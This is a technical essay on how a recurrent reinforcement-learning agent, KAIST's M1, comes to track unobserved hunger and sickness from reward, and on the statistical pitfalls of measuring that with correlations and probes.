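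M1 seems to be a similar case. The task makes it useful to track hunger and sickness in some form, and the design makes it likely that the form will be one number for each, in the true units. The recurrent part still has to learn from reward how much to add for a rest or a run, which the design doesn't specify. It is fair to call that learning "unsupervised" if the word means that there was no target. The variables are "unobserved" only in a qualified sense, because the agent saw both once and could calculate them from then on.

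### Four changes to the experiment

An experimenter could separate these influences by changing one feature at a time. The outcomes below are predictions based on the rules of the environment and the argument above.

If the agent received 0.25 for both variables at the start of every life, whatever their true values, it could still know its hunger exactly from its first filling meal onwards. Bonet proves that when actions have fixed outcomes, the set of states an agent must consider possible never grows. It shrinks only if an action leads from two of them to the same state or an observation rules one out. A filling meal reduces hunger to 0 from any level, so only one value remains possible.

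Sickness has no such event, and each action moves all its possible levels by the same amount. If the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, an agent that adds up every change correctly will still have a typical error of about 0.14. It can remove this error by resting, assuming that sickness can't fall below 0. An animal that eats prey at its first step has a sickness between 0.05 and 0.55. Eleven steps of rest bring every level in this range to 0, while hunger rises only to 0.55, which is still safe. Running is a much worse way to learn the level because it could kill the animal. Four runs after the meal would put sickness between 0.45 and 0.95, and the animal would learn something about its level only if it survived.

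Without the starting values, then, the correlation should fall slightly for hunger and further for sickness. The outputs would also lose their tie to the true units, and might be swapped, inverted or mixed. The experimenter could test that second effect separately by keeping the starting values but giving $1-s_0$ in the first position and $1-h_0$ in the second. The agent would have the same information as before. If the argument about shared inputs is right, its estimate should also be swapped and inverted, with a first number that falls as sickness rises.

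The recurrent foragers of Sokoloski and colleagues come close to testing what happens when the starting value is withheld, since those without the satiety signal never received satiety as an input and still tracked it. The match isn't exact, because an idle agent in that task lives for 200 frames, so every life apparently starts at the same satiety, and training can build that constant into the weights. As with the filling meal, food that would take satiety past 100 leaves it at exactly 100, so an agent can work out its satiety by overeating. This may partly explain why the recurrent agents without the signal wasted so much food, though Sokoloski and colleagues did not test it.

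A second change would widen the output from two numbers to 64. The animal should live at least as long, provided training still works, but no single number would have to track hunger. The network could represent hunger across many outputs and use the spare capacity for other things, such as the last few objects it met. The starting values would also constrain the code less. If they filled two of the 64 places and the rest began at zero, the zeros would mark the first step, and the network could use a different code from the second step on. The experimenter would need a probe that combines the outputs to find hunger.

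In the recurrent foragers, which had a wider memory of 128 units, satiety and the time until the next meal explained only a moderate share of the variation in expected reward. Sokoloski and colleagues concluded that other unobserved variables also influenced it. Width also mattered for training, since some of their recurrent agents with smaller layers failed to learn the task and ended up doing nothing.

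If hunger rose at random, the agent would have to estimate it instead of adding it up. For example, each rest might add either 0 or 0.10 with equal probability, so that the average is still 0.05. After a filling meal and twelve rests, the agent's best guess is a hunger of 0.60, but there is about a 19 per cent chance that hunger is above 0.70, or slightly less given that the agent has survived. After a filling meal and four runs, which still add exactly 0.15 each, the best guess is also 0.60, but hunger cannot be above 0.70. An agent that stores only its best guess would treat the two situations as equally dangerous.

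With only two outputs, M1 would have no room for a separate measure of uncertainty. It might do better with a number that runs higher than the best guess after a long rest, so that it eats earlier. The correlation with true hunger would then fall because the agent had become better at surviving. There is also a ceiling that no agent could exceed, since the most that any function of the history can correlate with hunger is

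$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(h \mid \text{history})]}{\operatorname{Var}(h)}}$$

If hunger had a standard deviation of 0.20 over the test episodes and the history left a typical uncertainty of 0.12, the ceiling would be 0.80. Under the actual rules the uncertainty is zero, so the ceiling for the 0.98 figure is 1.

Finally, the experimenter could add a variable that has no effect on death or anything else, such as one that rises when the handwritten digit leans right and falls when it leans left. No Q-value depends on this variable, so no correction would teach the network to track it. With only two outputs, tracking it would also leave less room for useful variables. A later section describes experiments on other agents that measured what happens to irrelevant variables.

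The most informative version would treat this useless variable the same way as hunger, giving the network a third output between 0 and 1 and the variable's true value at the first step. If the third output then followed the variable through the episode, the design would be enough to produce tracking without reward. More likely, the output would drift away from the variable within a few steps or come to serve a more useful purpose, while the other two outputs continued to follow hunger and sickness.

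## Why reward alone can produce an estimate

M1's two outputs came to track hunger and sickness, although training never compared the outputs with either variable. The theoretical explanation has four premises. First, the best action depends on the unobserved variable. Second, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing an action. Third, a network that cannot store its whole history must therefore keep something that serves the same purpose as the belief. Fourth, training on errors in the Q-values pushes the network towards keeping it. All four are plausible for the survival task, but each can fail in other environments or imply less than it seems to.

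### Why the animal's condition matters to its choices

Suppose a predator appears, and the animal will be killed with probability 0.6 if it stays put. Running lowers that danger but raises sickness by 0.10. At a sickness of 0.20, running is clearly better, since sickness rises only to 0.30. At a sickness of 0.90, running raises it to 1.0, which is certain death, so the animal does better to stay, with at most a 40 per cent chance of surviving. The best action depends on sickness, even though the animal sees the same picture in both cases.

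Cho and colleagues sorted the trained agents' choices by the animal's levels of hunger and sickness at the time. M1 and B1 responded differently to the same class of object depending on these levels, while the choices of B2, which has no information about them, hardly changed.

But a variable can be deadly without affecting the best action. In a version of the environment with no predators and prey at every step, the animal can live indefinitely by alternating between eating and resting. Each meal adds 0.05 to sickness, each rest takes 0.05 away, and after the first meal hunger never rises above 0.05. The animal only needs to remember whether it has just eaten. Hunger would still kill it if it stopped eating, but reward would not train a network to track hunger any more finely than that. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that no theorem can show that an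 agent must distinguish between situations if none of its goals depend on the difference.

### What the belief keeps

Write $b_h$ for the belief after a history $h$. Lambrechts and colleagues state the key fact as an equation, which in slightly different letters is

$$Q(h,a) = \bar{Q}(b_h, a)$$

Two animals with different pasts but the same belief therefore have the same prospects. To see why, write $R(s,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and split the Q-value into the next reward and everything after it:

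$$\bar{Q}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} \bar{Q}(b',a')$$

The first term averages the reward over the states the agent considers possible. The second averages over the agent's possible next observations, whose probabilities also depend on the belief. Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ from the old belief, the action and the observation, so the right-hand side depends on the history only through the old belief.

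A summary with this property is called a sufficient statistic. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Åström's 1965 work with showing that beliefs are sufficient statistics. It places the belief in a wider family, which includes any summary that preserves the information needed for control and that the agent can update from the summary's previous value, the last action and the new observation.

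In the survival task, the belief about the animal's body shrinks to a single point, because the starting values, the objects and the actions determine hunger and sickness exactly. After any history, then,

$$b_h(\text{hunger}, \text{sickness}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the true pair} \\ 0 & \text{for every other pair} \end{cases}$$

The Q-values thus depend only on the object in view and the true hunger and sickness. These are B1's inputs at every step, so B1's return is a ceiling for M1, and M1 can come close to it.

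This assumes that the agent reads the digits correctly. Cho and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to M1's image outputs, and it identified the class of about 98 per cent of the training pictures. A misreading corrupts the estimate only if the agent eats, because staying and running have the same effect on the body whatever the object is.

### What a limited memory has to keep

With three actions and four classes of object, there are 12 possible combinations per step and about 62 billion different histories after ten steps. But hunger and sickness move in units of 0.05 between 0 and 1, so the animal has at most 21 × 21 = 441 possible conditions. M1 carries only two numbers from step to step, which are enough to represent the animal's condition but can't practically store its history.

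Even so, Nayebi points out that the classical results show only that optimal behaviour *can* be built on beliefs, not that an agent needs them. Nayebi then proves a result about what a capable agent must remember. In its setting, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and both histories end with the same observation. An agent that remembers which history it had wins 80 per cent of its bets. An agent whose memory is the same after both has to bet the same way each time, so it wins only 50 per cent on average, which is 37.5 per cent fewer than it could have won.

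In general, if the two probabilities lie at least $m$ above and below one half, and the memory merges such histories in a fraction $q$ of cases, the average loss is at least

$$q \cdot \frac{2m}{1+2m}$$

An agent that loses less than this cannot have merged them so often. The theorem applies to agents that do well on a range of bets, whereas M1 had a single task. But the predator poses a problem of the same form. M1 would choose wrongly in one of two cases if its memory were the same at a sickness of 0.20 as at 0.90.

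Where the right choice is the same, a memory is free to merge histories, so a summary coarser than the belief may do. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare three kinds of summary. The finest, which includes the belief, predicts the next reward and the next observation. A coarser kind predicts the reward and its own next value. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes the coarsest grouping of histories along these lines as keeping precisely what the agent needs to predict reward and make decisions. The coarsest of the three only has to give the right Q-values. For a summary $\phi$, this means that

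$$\phi(h_1) = \phi(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(h_1,a) = Q(h_2,a) \text{ for every action } a$$

Ni and colleagues prove that each finer summary also meets the conditions for the coarser ones, but not the other way round. They put recurrent agents trained only on reward in the coarsest category. M1 is trained this way.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to predict reward in a task designed for mice, in which an odour is usually followed by a drop of liquid. The task has 25 states, so a belief consists of 25 probabilities. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, but their activity contained much less information about the belief than that of larger networks.

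M1 can discard less information about the body. Suppose hunger is at 0.95 and nothing is in view. Every action then raises hunger to 1.0, and the animal dies whether its sickness is 0.05 or 0.60, so a summary that took the empty scene into account could omit sickness. But M1's recurrent part computes its estimate from the previous picture and action, without the current picture. The next object might be prey, and then sickness would matter. M1's two numbers have to work for all four classes of object, so there are few conditions of the body that it could safely represent with the same values.

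### Telling a hunger of 0.2 from one of 0.6

The risk of dying from hunger is zero up to a hunger of 0.7, so an animal at 0.2 is no safer at this moment than one at 0.6. Under the criterion in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, an agent can treat two states alike if they lead to identical sequences of expected future rewards. In the survival task, the expected reward at a later step is the probability of still being alive. If the animal only rests and meets no predators, that probability stays at 1 for ten rests from a hunger of 0.2, but for only two from 0.6. The sequences differ from the third rest onwards, so the two hunger levels do not meet the criterion.

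The difference can change what the animal should do now. Suppose it finds rotten food, which resets hunger to 0 as prey does but adds 0.25 to sickness instead of 0.05. It could refuse the food and wait for prey, which turns up after roughly one rest in four. At a hunger of 0.6, it has two chances to find prey before resting becomes dangerous, and about a 44 per cent probability of finding some. At 0.2, it has ten chances and a probability of about 94 per cent. These figures ignore the extra hunger from fleeing predators, which would make waiting riskier in both cases. If its sickness is moderate, the animal has good reason to eat the rotten food at 0.6 and to wait for prey at 0.2.

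In other cases, the agent doesn't need to tell the two levels apart. If the discount factor were 0, the agent would count only the next reward, which is always 1, so it would have no reason to track hunger. A meal also removes the difference, because it brings hunger to 0 from either level.

If eating is best at both hunger levels when prey is in view, a rule for choosing actions can ignore the difference. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this coarser grouping, called policy irrelevance, which puts states together if they have the same best action. But M1 learns a Q-value for every action, and the value of staying is lower at 0.6 than at 0.2 even if the animal is about to eat. Lambrechts and colleagues note that Q-values generally require a richer summary of the history than the best policy does. M1 therefore has to track hunger to learn accurate Q-values,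 even when hunger doesn't affect the choice.

### Encoding hunger without matching it

Suppose a network stores $z = \phi(\text{hunger})$, where $\phi$ is any one-to-one function. The layers that read $z$ can undo the code and compute

$$\tilde{Q}(z,a) = \bar{Q}(\phi^{-1}(z), a)$$

with sickness and the picture left out of the notation. As with the mixed code for hunger and sickness described earlier, the agent behaves identically and earns the same reward.

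The correlation with hunger, however, depends on how the network stores it. If hunger is spread evenly between 0 and 1, storing its square gives a correlation of 0.97, and storing 1 minus hunger gives −1. The network could also swap the two halves of the scale, adding 0.5 to every level below 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 from the rest. The correlation would then be −0.5, although the stored number would still determine hunger exactly.

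The argument from sufficiency therefore implies that the network's memory will contain information about hunger, but not that any one number will rise linearly with it. Nayebi's result has a similar limit. If two agents do well on the same bets and keep only the distinctions those bets require, their memories must agree, but only up to an invertible recoding. Cho and colleagues require more, since they define estimating a hidden variable as producing outputs "linearly proportional" to it. For M1, the linear relationship probably comes from the two-number output and the true starting values.

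A network may learn one code rather than another because it is easier to update. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) study networks with a linear recurrent update in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. Such a network cannot in general apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies probabilities and rescales them. But if each action rearranges the states in a fixed way, the network can store the logarithms of the probabilities without the rescaling and add the evidence from each observation. For example, an agent that considers two states equally likely starts with log-odds of 0. Two observations that are each four times as likely in the first state raise the log-odds to 1.39 and then 2.77, which correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.94 for that state.

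M1 can easily update a stored value of hunger itself, because each rest adds 0.05 to it. A network that stored the square of hunger would have to turn $z$ into $(\sqrt{z} + 0.05)^2$ at each rest. This may be another reason why training produced a stored value that is nearly linear in hunger.

### How a death reaches the recurrent weights

Suppose M1's recurrent part has learned to reset its first number after a meal, but adds only $w = 0.03$ for each rest. After 18 rests, hunger is at 0.90 and the estimate is at 0.54. The final network predicts a return of 12 from staying. The animal rests again and dies. Since no more rewards follow, the target for that Q-value is just the last reward, 1, so the prediction was too high by 11.

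The error adjusts the final network and passes through it to the estimate, as described earlier. Suppose again that the Q-value of staying falls by 20 for each unit of the estimate. Backpropagation through time then carries the correction back to the steps that produced the estimate. Write the recurrent part's update as before, $e_{t+1} = f_w(e_t, x_t)$, where $e_t$ is the estimate and $x_t$ the object and action at step $t$. Then

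$$\frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial e_t} \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \frac{\partial e_t}{\partial e_{k+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial f_w(e_k, x_k)}{\partial w}$$

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of $w$ at step $k$. Each of the 18 rests contributes 1 to the sum, so the derivative is −20 × 18 = −360. With a step size of one millionth, the correction raises $w$ by 0.000001 × 11 × 360, or about 0.004. The next time the animal rests 18 times after a meal, the estimate will be 0.61. The true hunger of 0.90 played no part in the calculation.

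The correction stops at the meal, because the reset makes the later estimate independent of the earlier one. This is the right place to stop, since nothing before the meal affects the animal's present hunger. The correction also reaches the image network, whose readings of earlier pictures feed into the estimate, so a death can help correct a misreading from many steps before.

A death also has a slower effect on earlier steps. Low Q-values spread backwards from it over many updates, just as high ones spread backwards from a reward. The network can then learn that a hunger of 0.60 is worse than one of 0.20, though neither carries any immediate risk.

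The agent is never told what caused a death. When a predator kills a well-fed agent, the error may wrongly push the hunger estimate up. But such deaths occur at all levels of hunger and always with a predator in view, so over many lives the final network can learn to predict them from the picture. Deaths from hunger follow long stretches without a meal, whatever is in view, so predicting them requires a number that reflects those stretches.

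### Where training can fall short

The correction to $w$ had the right sign only because the final network already treated a higher first number as worse. At the start of training, the final network's weights are arbitrary, so the same death could equally have lowered $w$. The recurrent part needs a final network that interprets its numbers correctly, which the final network can learn to do only if those numbers are already informative. The starting values probably help M1 overcome this problem. At the first step of every life, the final network receives true hunger and sickness, so it can learn that higher values mean a shorter life before the recurrent part has learned anything.

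No general theorem guarantees success. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) cites results showing that learning in partially observable environments is intractable in the worst case. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates a theorem that Q-learning on a summary that preserves the Q-values converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink appropriately. But the theorem assumes the summary is given, whereas M1 has to learn its summary and its Q-values together.

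Long chains of steps are harder to learn from because the influence of early steps can fade. If each update kept only 90 per cent of the previous estimate, the first of the 18 rests would have just 17 per cent of the influence of the last one. The correction also stops at the beginning of a sub-episode, because the training program treats the estimate stored there as fixed. Cho and colleagues found that sequential updates over 20, 60 or 80 steps all gave better returns than the alternative method, which used 8 to 12. Returns were best at 60 steps, so longer chains did not always help.

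In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) raise a different objection, that reward may not need to shape the recurrent weights at all. They froze recurrent networks at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. On a benchmark of 18 memory tasks, a frozen network with linear recurrence scored 0.464, against 0.458 for its trained counterpart. A frozen GRU reached 89 per cent of the trained GRU's score. A large random network reacts to its inputs in so many ways that the trained layers can often extract the necessary information from its activity.

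An agent can thus perform well and have information about an unobserved variable in its recurrent state without having gained that information through training on reward. In Hennig and colleagues' 50-unit networks, a linear probe explained 41 per cent of the variation in the belief before training and 67 per cent afterwards, so the second figure alone would overstate what training added.

This explanation fits M1 poorly. M1's recurrent part passes on only two numbers, so the final network has no large pool of random responses to draw on. M1's task is also close to counting, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks. Cho and colleagues did not test a frozen M1, but a random function with two outputs would be very unlikely to add a steady amount for each rest and return to zero after a meal.

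## Measuring the match across rollouts

The direct evidence that M1's outputs track hunger and sickness is that they correlate with them at 0.98 and 0.95. Correlations this high are easier to get than they seem. In the worked episode above, a counter that ignores how running affects hunger still correlates with hunger at 0.96, and two slowly drifting series can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. The strength of the KAIST evidence therefore depends on what other signals would score nearly as well.

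### What a correlation ignores

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Write $e_t$ for the agent's estimate of hunger at step $t$ and $h_t$ for true hunger, with a bar for the average over the episode. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (e_t - \bar e)(h_t - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (e_t - \bar e)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2}}$$

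The numerator is large when the estimate and hunger are above their respective averages at the same steps. The denominator measures how much both lists vary, and dividing by it keeps $r$ between −1 and 1.

Because of this subtraction and division, the result doesn't depend on the scale or offset of the estimate. Suppose the estimate always equals half of hunger plus 0.2. Then $e_t - \bar e = 0.5\,(h_t - \bar h)$, and

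$$r = \frac{0.5 \sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2}{0.5 \sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2} = 1$$

This estimate is correct only when hunger is 0.4. When the animal has just eaten, the estimate is 0.2. When hunger is 0.9, close to death, the estimate is 0.65, which would be a safe level of hunger. The estimate would still count as linearly proportional to hunger, which is all that Cho and colleagues require, and the agent's final network could learn to convert the scale.

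Showing that the estimate is in true units requires the absolute error, the average distance between $e_t$ and $h_t$, which Cho and colleagues don't report. The correlation gives only a rough idea of it. If hunger has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within an episode, the best straight line from the estimate to hunger leaves a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With a standard deviation of 0.20, a correlation of 0.977 leaves an error of 0.04, slightly less than the effect of one rest, and a correlation of 0.945 leaves 0.065. The fitted line corrects the estimate's scale and offset, so the raw errors could be larger.

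The correlation also doesn't show where the errors fall. An agent that feeds itself well probably spends most of its life with hunger below 0.7, so those steps dominate the sum. An estimate that levelled off at 0.7 would still correlate almost as well with true hunger, even though it would be wrong at the levels that can kill the agent.

### Averaging over episodes or pooling their steps

An experimenter with 200 episodes can compute a correlation for each episode and average the results, or pool the steps from all the episodes and compute a single correlation. The two methods can give very different answers. Cho and colleagues compared the estimate with the true variables episode by episode and reported averages.

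Averaging the correlations from separate lives hides any error that stays constant through a life. For example, suppose hunger is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one three-step life, while the estimate is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. In a second life, hunger is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 while the estimate is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each life has a correlation of 1, so the average is also 1. Pooling the six steps gives −0.2, because the hungrier animal has the lower estimates. For M1, such errors are more likely in sickness than in hunger, since no meal resets them.

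Pooling has the opposite weakness. Suppose an output equals the average sickness of each life and stays constant throughout it. If half the variance in sickness lies between lives, the pooled correlation is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, even though the output tracks no changes within a life. An output that kept its starting value would behave in much the same way. Within a single life, the correlation is undefined for both outputs because their variance is zero.

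Averaging also gives a short life the same weight as a long one, even though a high correlation is easy to get in a short life. If the animal rests a few times and is then killed by a predator, its hunger has risen in a straight line, and any number that rises at a constant rate correlates with it perfectly. With only two steps, the correlation is 1 or −1 whenever both numbers change.

An average also doesn't show the spread. If 190 episodes had a correlation of 0.99 and the other ten had 0.73, the average would be 0.977, the same as if all 200 had 0.977. The ten low-scoring episodes might share a cause, such as a misread digit at a meal. Cho and colleagues plot the estimate against the truth for two episodes but give no spread for the rest.

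The 200 episodes all come from M1 trained with one assignment of digits, so they show how well that agent tracks its body across episodes, but not how often training produces such an agent. Cho and colleagues trained M1 with three other assignments and found similar returns. That doesn't guarantee similar correlations, because an agent can survive equally well with a different internal code.

### A counter that ignores running

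Suppose an output starts at the true value, adds 0.05 at every step and returns to 0 at a filling meal. It counts the steps since the last meal and treats a run like a rest. In the worked episode, it would give these values:

| After step | Event | True hunger | Counter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | Stay | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | Run | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
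| 3 | Eat prey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Stay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | Stay | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | Run | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Stay | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The sum in the numerator of the correlation is 0.164. The sums of squares in the denominator are 0.200 for hunger and 0.147 for the counter, so

$$r = \frac{0.164}{\sqrt{0.200 \times 0.147}} \approx 0.96$$

Most of the correlation comes from the meal. Hunger falls by 0.50 at step 3, far more than it changes at any other step, and the counter falls at the same time. Both climb again after the meal. The counter underestimates hunger by another 0.10 with each run, which hardly affects the correlation but could easily kill the animal. After a filling meal and four runs, hunger is 0.60 and the counter reads 0.20.

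The counter's 0.96 comes from a single short episode and M1's 0.98 from 200 episodes, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The counter might score higher or lower on the same 200 episodes. Without that result, it is unclear how much of M1's 0.98 reflects anything beyond the time since the last meal.

Sickness needs its own comparison variables. The number of steps since birth contains no information about what the animal did, yet in this episode it correlates with sickness at 0.51, compared with only −0.28 for hunger. Hunger and sickness are also related to each other, since running raises both and resting moves them in opposite directions, and their correlation here is −0.32. A full report would therefore include each output's correlation with the other variable, to rule out that one output follows a mixture of the two.

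One remedy is to score the estimate only at steps where hunger and the counter disagree, using absolute error rather than correlation. At the three steps where they differ, hunger is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.30 and the counter is 0.40, 0.15 and 0.20. Because the gap is always 0.10, the counter correlates perfectly with hunger, just as an accurate estimate would. The absolute error distinguishes the two because it is 0.10 for the counter and 0 for an accurate estimate.

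Correlating the changes from step to step doesn't distinguish the counter from hunger either. It raises the correlation to 0.98, because the drop at the meal dominates even more. Leaving out the meal shows the difference, because the counter rises by 0.05 at every remaining step, while hunger rises by 0.05 after a rest and 0.15 after a run.

That suggests a test which works whatever the scale of the output. For all steps after the first filling meal, the experimenter fits

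$$e_t \approx a + b_{\text{stay}}\,n_{\text{stay}} + b_{\text{run}}\,n_{\text{run}}$$

where $n_{\text{stay}}$ and $n_{\text{run}}$ count the rests and runs since the last such meal. An output that follows hunger has a $b_{\text{run}}$ three times as large as its $b_{\text{stay}}$. For the counter, the two are equal.

An experimenter can also write the histories instead of collecting them from the agent, because M1's recurrent part accepts any sequence of pictures and actions. After a filling meal, twelve rests and four runs both bring hunger to 0.60, so an accurate estimate should end at the same value for both. The counter would end at 0.60 after the rests and 0.20 after the runs.

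Scripted histories also remove a feedback loop in M1's own episodes, where the estimate influences when the agent eats, and eating resets hunger. If an output rose by itself to some threshold, made the agent eat and then started again from zero, it would follow hunger fairly well in those episodes because it would have caused the meals. It would stop matching hunger on a script in which the meals come at other times.

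### Slow series that match by chance

Quantities that change slowly can correlate even when they are unrelated. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one.

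The usual test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Both of Yule's series fell fairly steadily for decades, so a high value in one year made a high value in the next year likely. The 46 years therefore provided far fewer than 46 independent observations. Yule illustrated this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Their correlation over a full period is zero, but a short stretch of each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation over that stretch is usually close to 1 or −1.

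More data doesn't always bring the correlation between two unrelated series closer to zero. A random walk is a series that takes an independent random step at each moment and keeps the running total. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved that the correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 in the limit of many steps. In their simulations with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 per cent of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. The correlation between the individual steps does tend to zero, but the running totals behave differently because an early step affects every later total.

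The risk of a chance match depends on whether something pulls the series back to its usual level. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck paths drift at random but keep returning to an average, and according to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025), their measured correlation converges to the true one as the record grows. Meals pull hunger back in a similar way, so chance matches with hunger should fade over a very long life. But an episode of about 40 steps contains only a few meals, so a match could still easily arise by chance.

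Neuroscientists have faced a question much like the one about M1 in their search for brain cells that represent Q-values, which they call action values. Many studies reported such cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from reward. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested the standard method on simulated cells. The method classified 42 per cent of the cells that did represent an action value as action-value cells, but it did the same for 42 per cent of cells whose firing followed a random walk unrelated to the task. About 10 per cent of the random-walk cells should have passed by chance.

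The same thing happened with real recordings from unrelated experiments. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein matched cells from a monkey's motor cortex with simulated action values, and 36 per cent of the cells appeared to represent those values. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not lower the rate of false detections. The neuroscientist Guido Meijer made the same point in a satirical 2021 study, in which 70 per cent of the mouse neurons correlated with the price of cryptocurrency, according to The Transmitter.

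As a remedy, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each cell with action values from other sessions. A cell that represents the values of its own session should match them better than it matches those of a session on a different day. Both sets of values drift in the same way, so this comparison allows for the drift. Random-walk cells passed this test only at the chance rate. Among cells recorded in the rat basal ganglia, the group of regions that includes the striatum, the share that seemed to represent an action value fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent.

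The stricter test recognised only 29 per cent of the simulated cells that did represent action values, so a cell that fails it may still represent them. The later *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* takes up the dispute and also attributes the difficulty to slow fluctuations in both neural activity and action values.

Randomly shuffling the time steps of one series is a poor test of whether two drifting series are related, because it destroys the drift along with the match. The shuffled series then correlate too weakly to be a fair baseline. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves this for distance correlation, a measure that also detects curved relationships and is zero in theory only when two variables are independent. As the walks get longer, the probability that the shuffling test wrongly declares independent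 walks to be related tends to 1. Distance correlation averaged 0.50 for pairs of independent walks of 5,000 steps, against 0.025 for the steps that made them up, so using a measure that detects more kinds of relationship does not protect against drift.

For M1, averaging over 200 episodes removes most of this danger, because chance correlations between independent walks are as often negative as positive and cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.49 per episode, the average of 200 would typically fall within 0.035 of zero, so drift alone cannot produce an average of 0.98, or even 0.20.

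Averaging can't remove a shape that all episodes share. If hunger tended to rise in the first steps of every life, an output that also rose then would match it each time, with the same sign. To measure how much of the correlation comes from such a shared shape, the experimenter pairs each episode's estimate with the hunger from another episode, aligning both at step 1 and cutting the longer one to the length of the shorter. Since the meals fall at different times, the correlation should drop sharply. If it stayed at, say, 0.40, a network could achieve that much correlation without any memory of the animal's own life.

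This comparison doesn't rule out the counter, which resets at the animal's own meals and so would also stop matching when paired with another life. The two controls address different errors, so a convincing result needs both.

### Probes and what they find

M1 has one output to compare with each variable. Most recurrent agents have dozens or hundreds of numbers in their recurrent state, and hunger need not line up with any single one. Researchers then fit a probe, which in the linear case computes

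$$\hat h_t = w \cdot z_t + b$$

where $z_t$ is the recurrent state, and the weights $w$ and offset $b$ minimise the squared distance to true hunger on some of the episodes. The experimenter then measures the error on episodes that played no part in the fitting.

When a network spreads a variable over several numbers, a linear probe detects it even if no single number correlates well with it. In the mixed code described earlier, neither output alone matches hunger well, but a linear probe that combines the two recovers it exactly. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also recover hunger from codes that no straight line fits, such as one that swaps the upper and lower halves of the hunger scale.

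The more flexible a probe is, the harder its success is to interpret. Suppose a recurrent state held a plain list of the last 20 objects and actions. In the survival task, every step without a filling meal adds at least 0.05 to hunger, so once an animal has eaten its fill, the list includes its latest filling meal for as long as it lives. A flexible probe could find that meal, count the rests and runs after it and calculate hunger almost perfectly. But the network itself would not have computed hunger, and the network's choices might not depend on it.

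Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They devised a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learns rather than from the representation. They applied it to ELMo, a language model whose internal numbers for each word can be used to predict its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word.

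A linear probe reached an accuracy of 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A neural-network probe reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural-network probe. The neural-network probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it was flexible enough to memorise most of the control task. Shrinking its inner layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

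Control tasks are still the usual baseline, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them that way, but they rely on random labels not already being present in the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48 per cent on random labels. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the same paper suggested otherwise. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the control labels are easy to read from the network, rather than that the probe is too strong.

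Hunger is a number, not a category, so its control needs a different score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geographical knowledge, shuffled the true values among the examples, refitted the probe and computed

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on the shuffled values}}$$

If a probe's typical error was 0.04 on true hunger and 0.20 on shuffled hunger, the error reduction would be 0.8. Unlike places on a map, an agent's hunger values have an order in time. The experimenter should swap whole episodes and leave the steps within each one in order, for the reason Zhu and Xie give.

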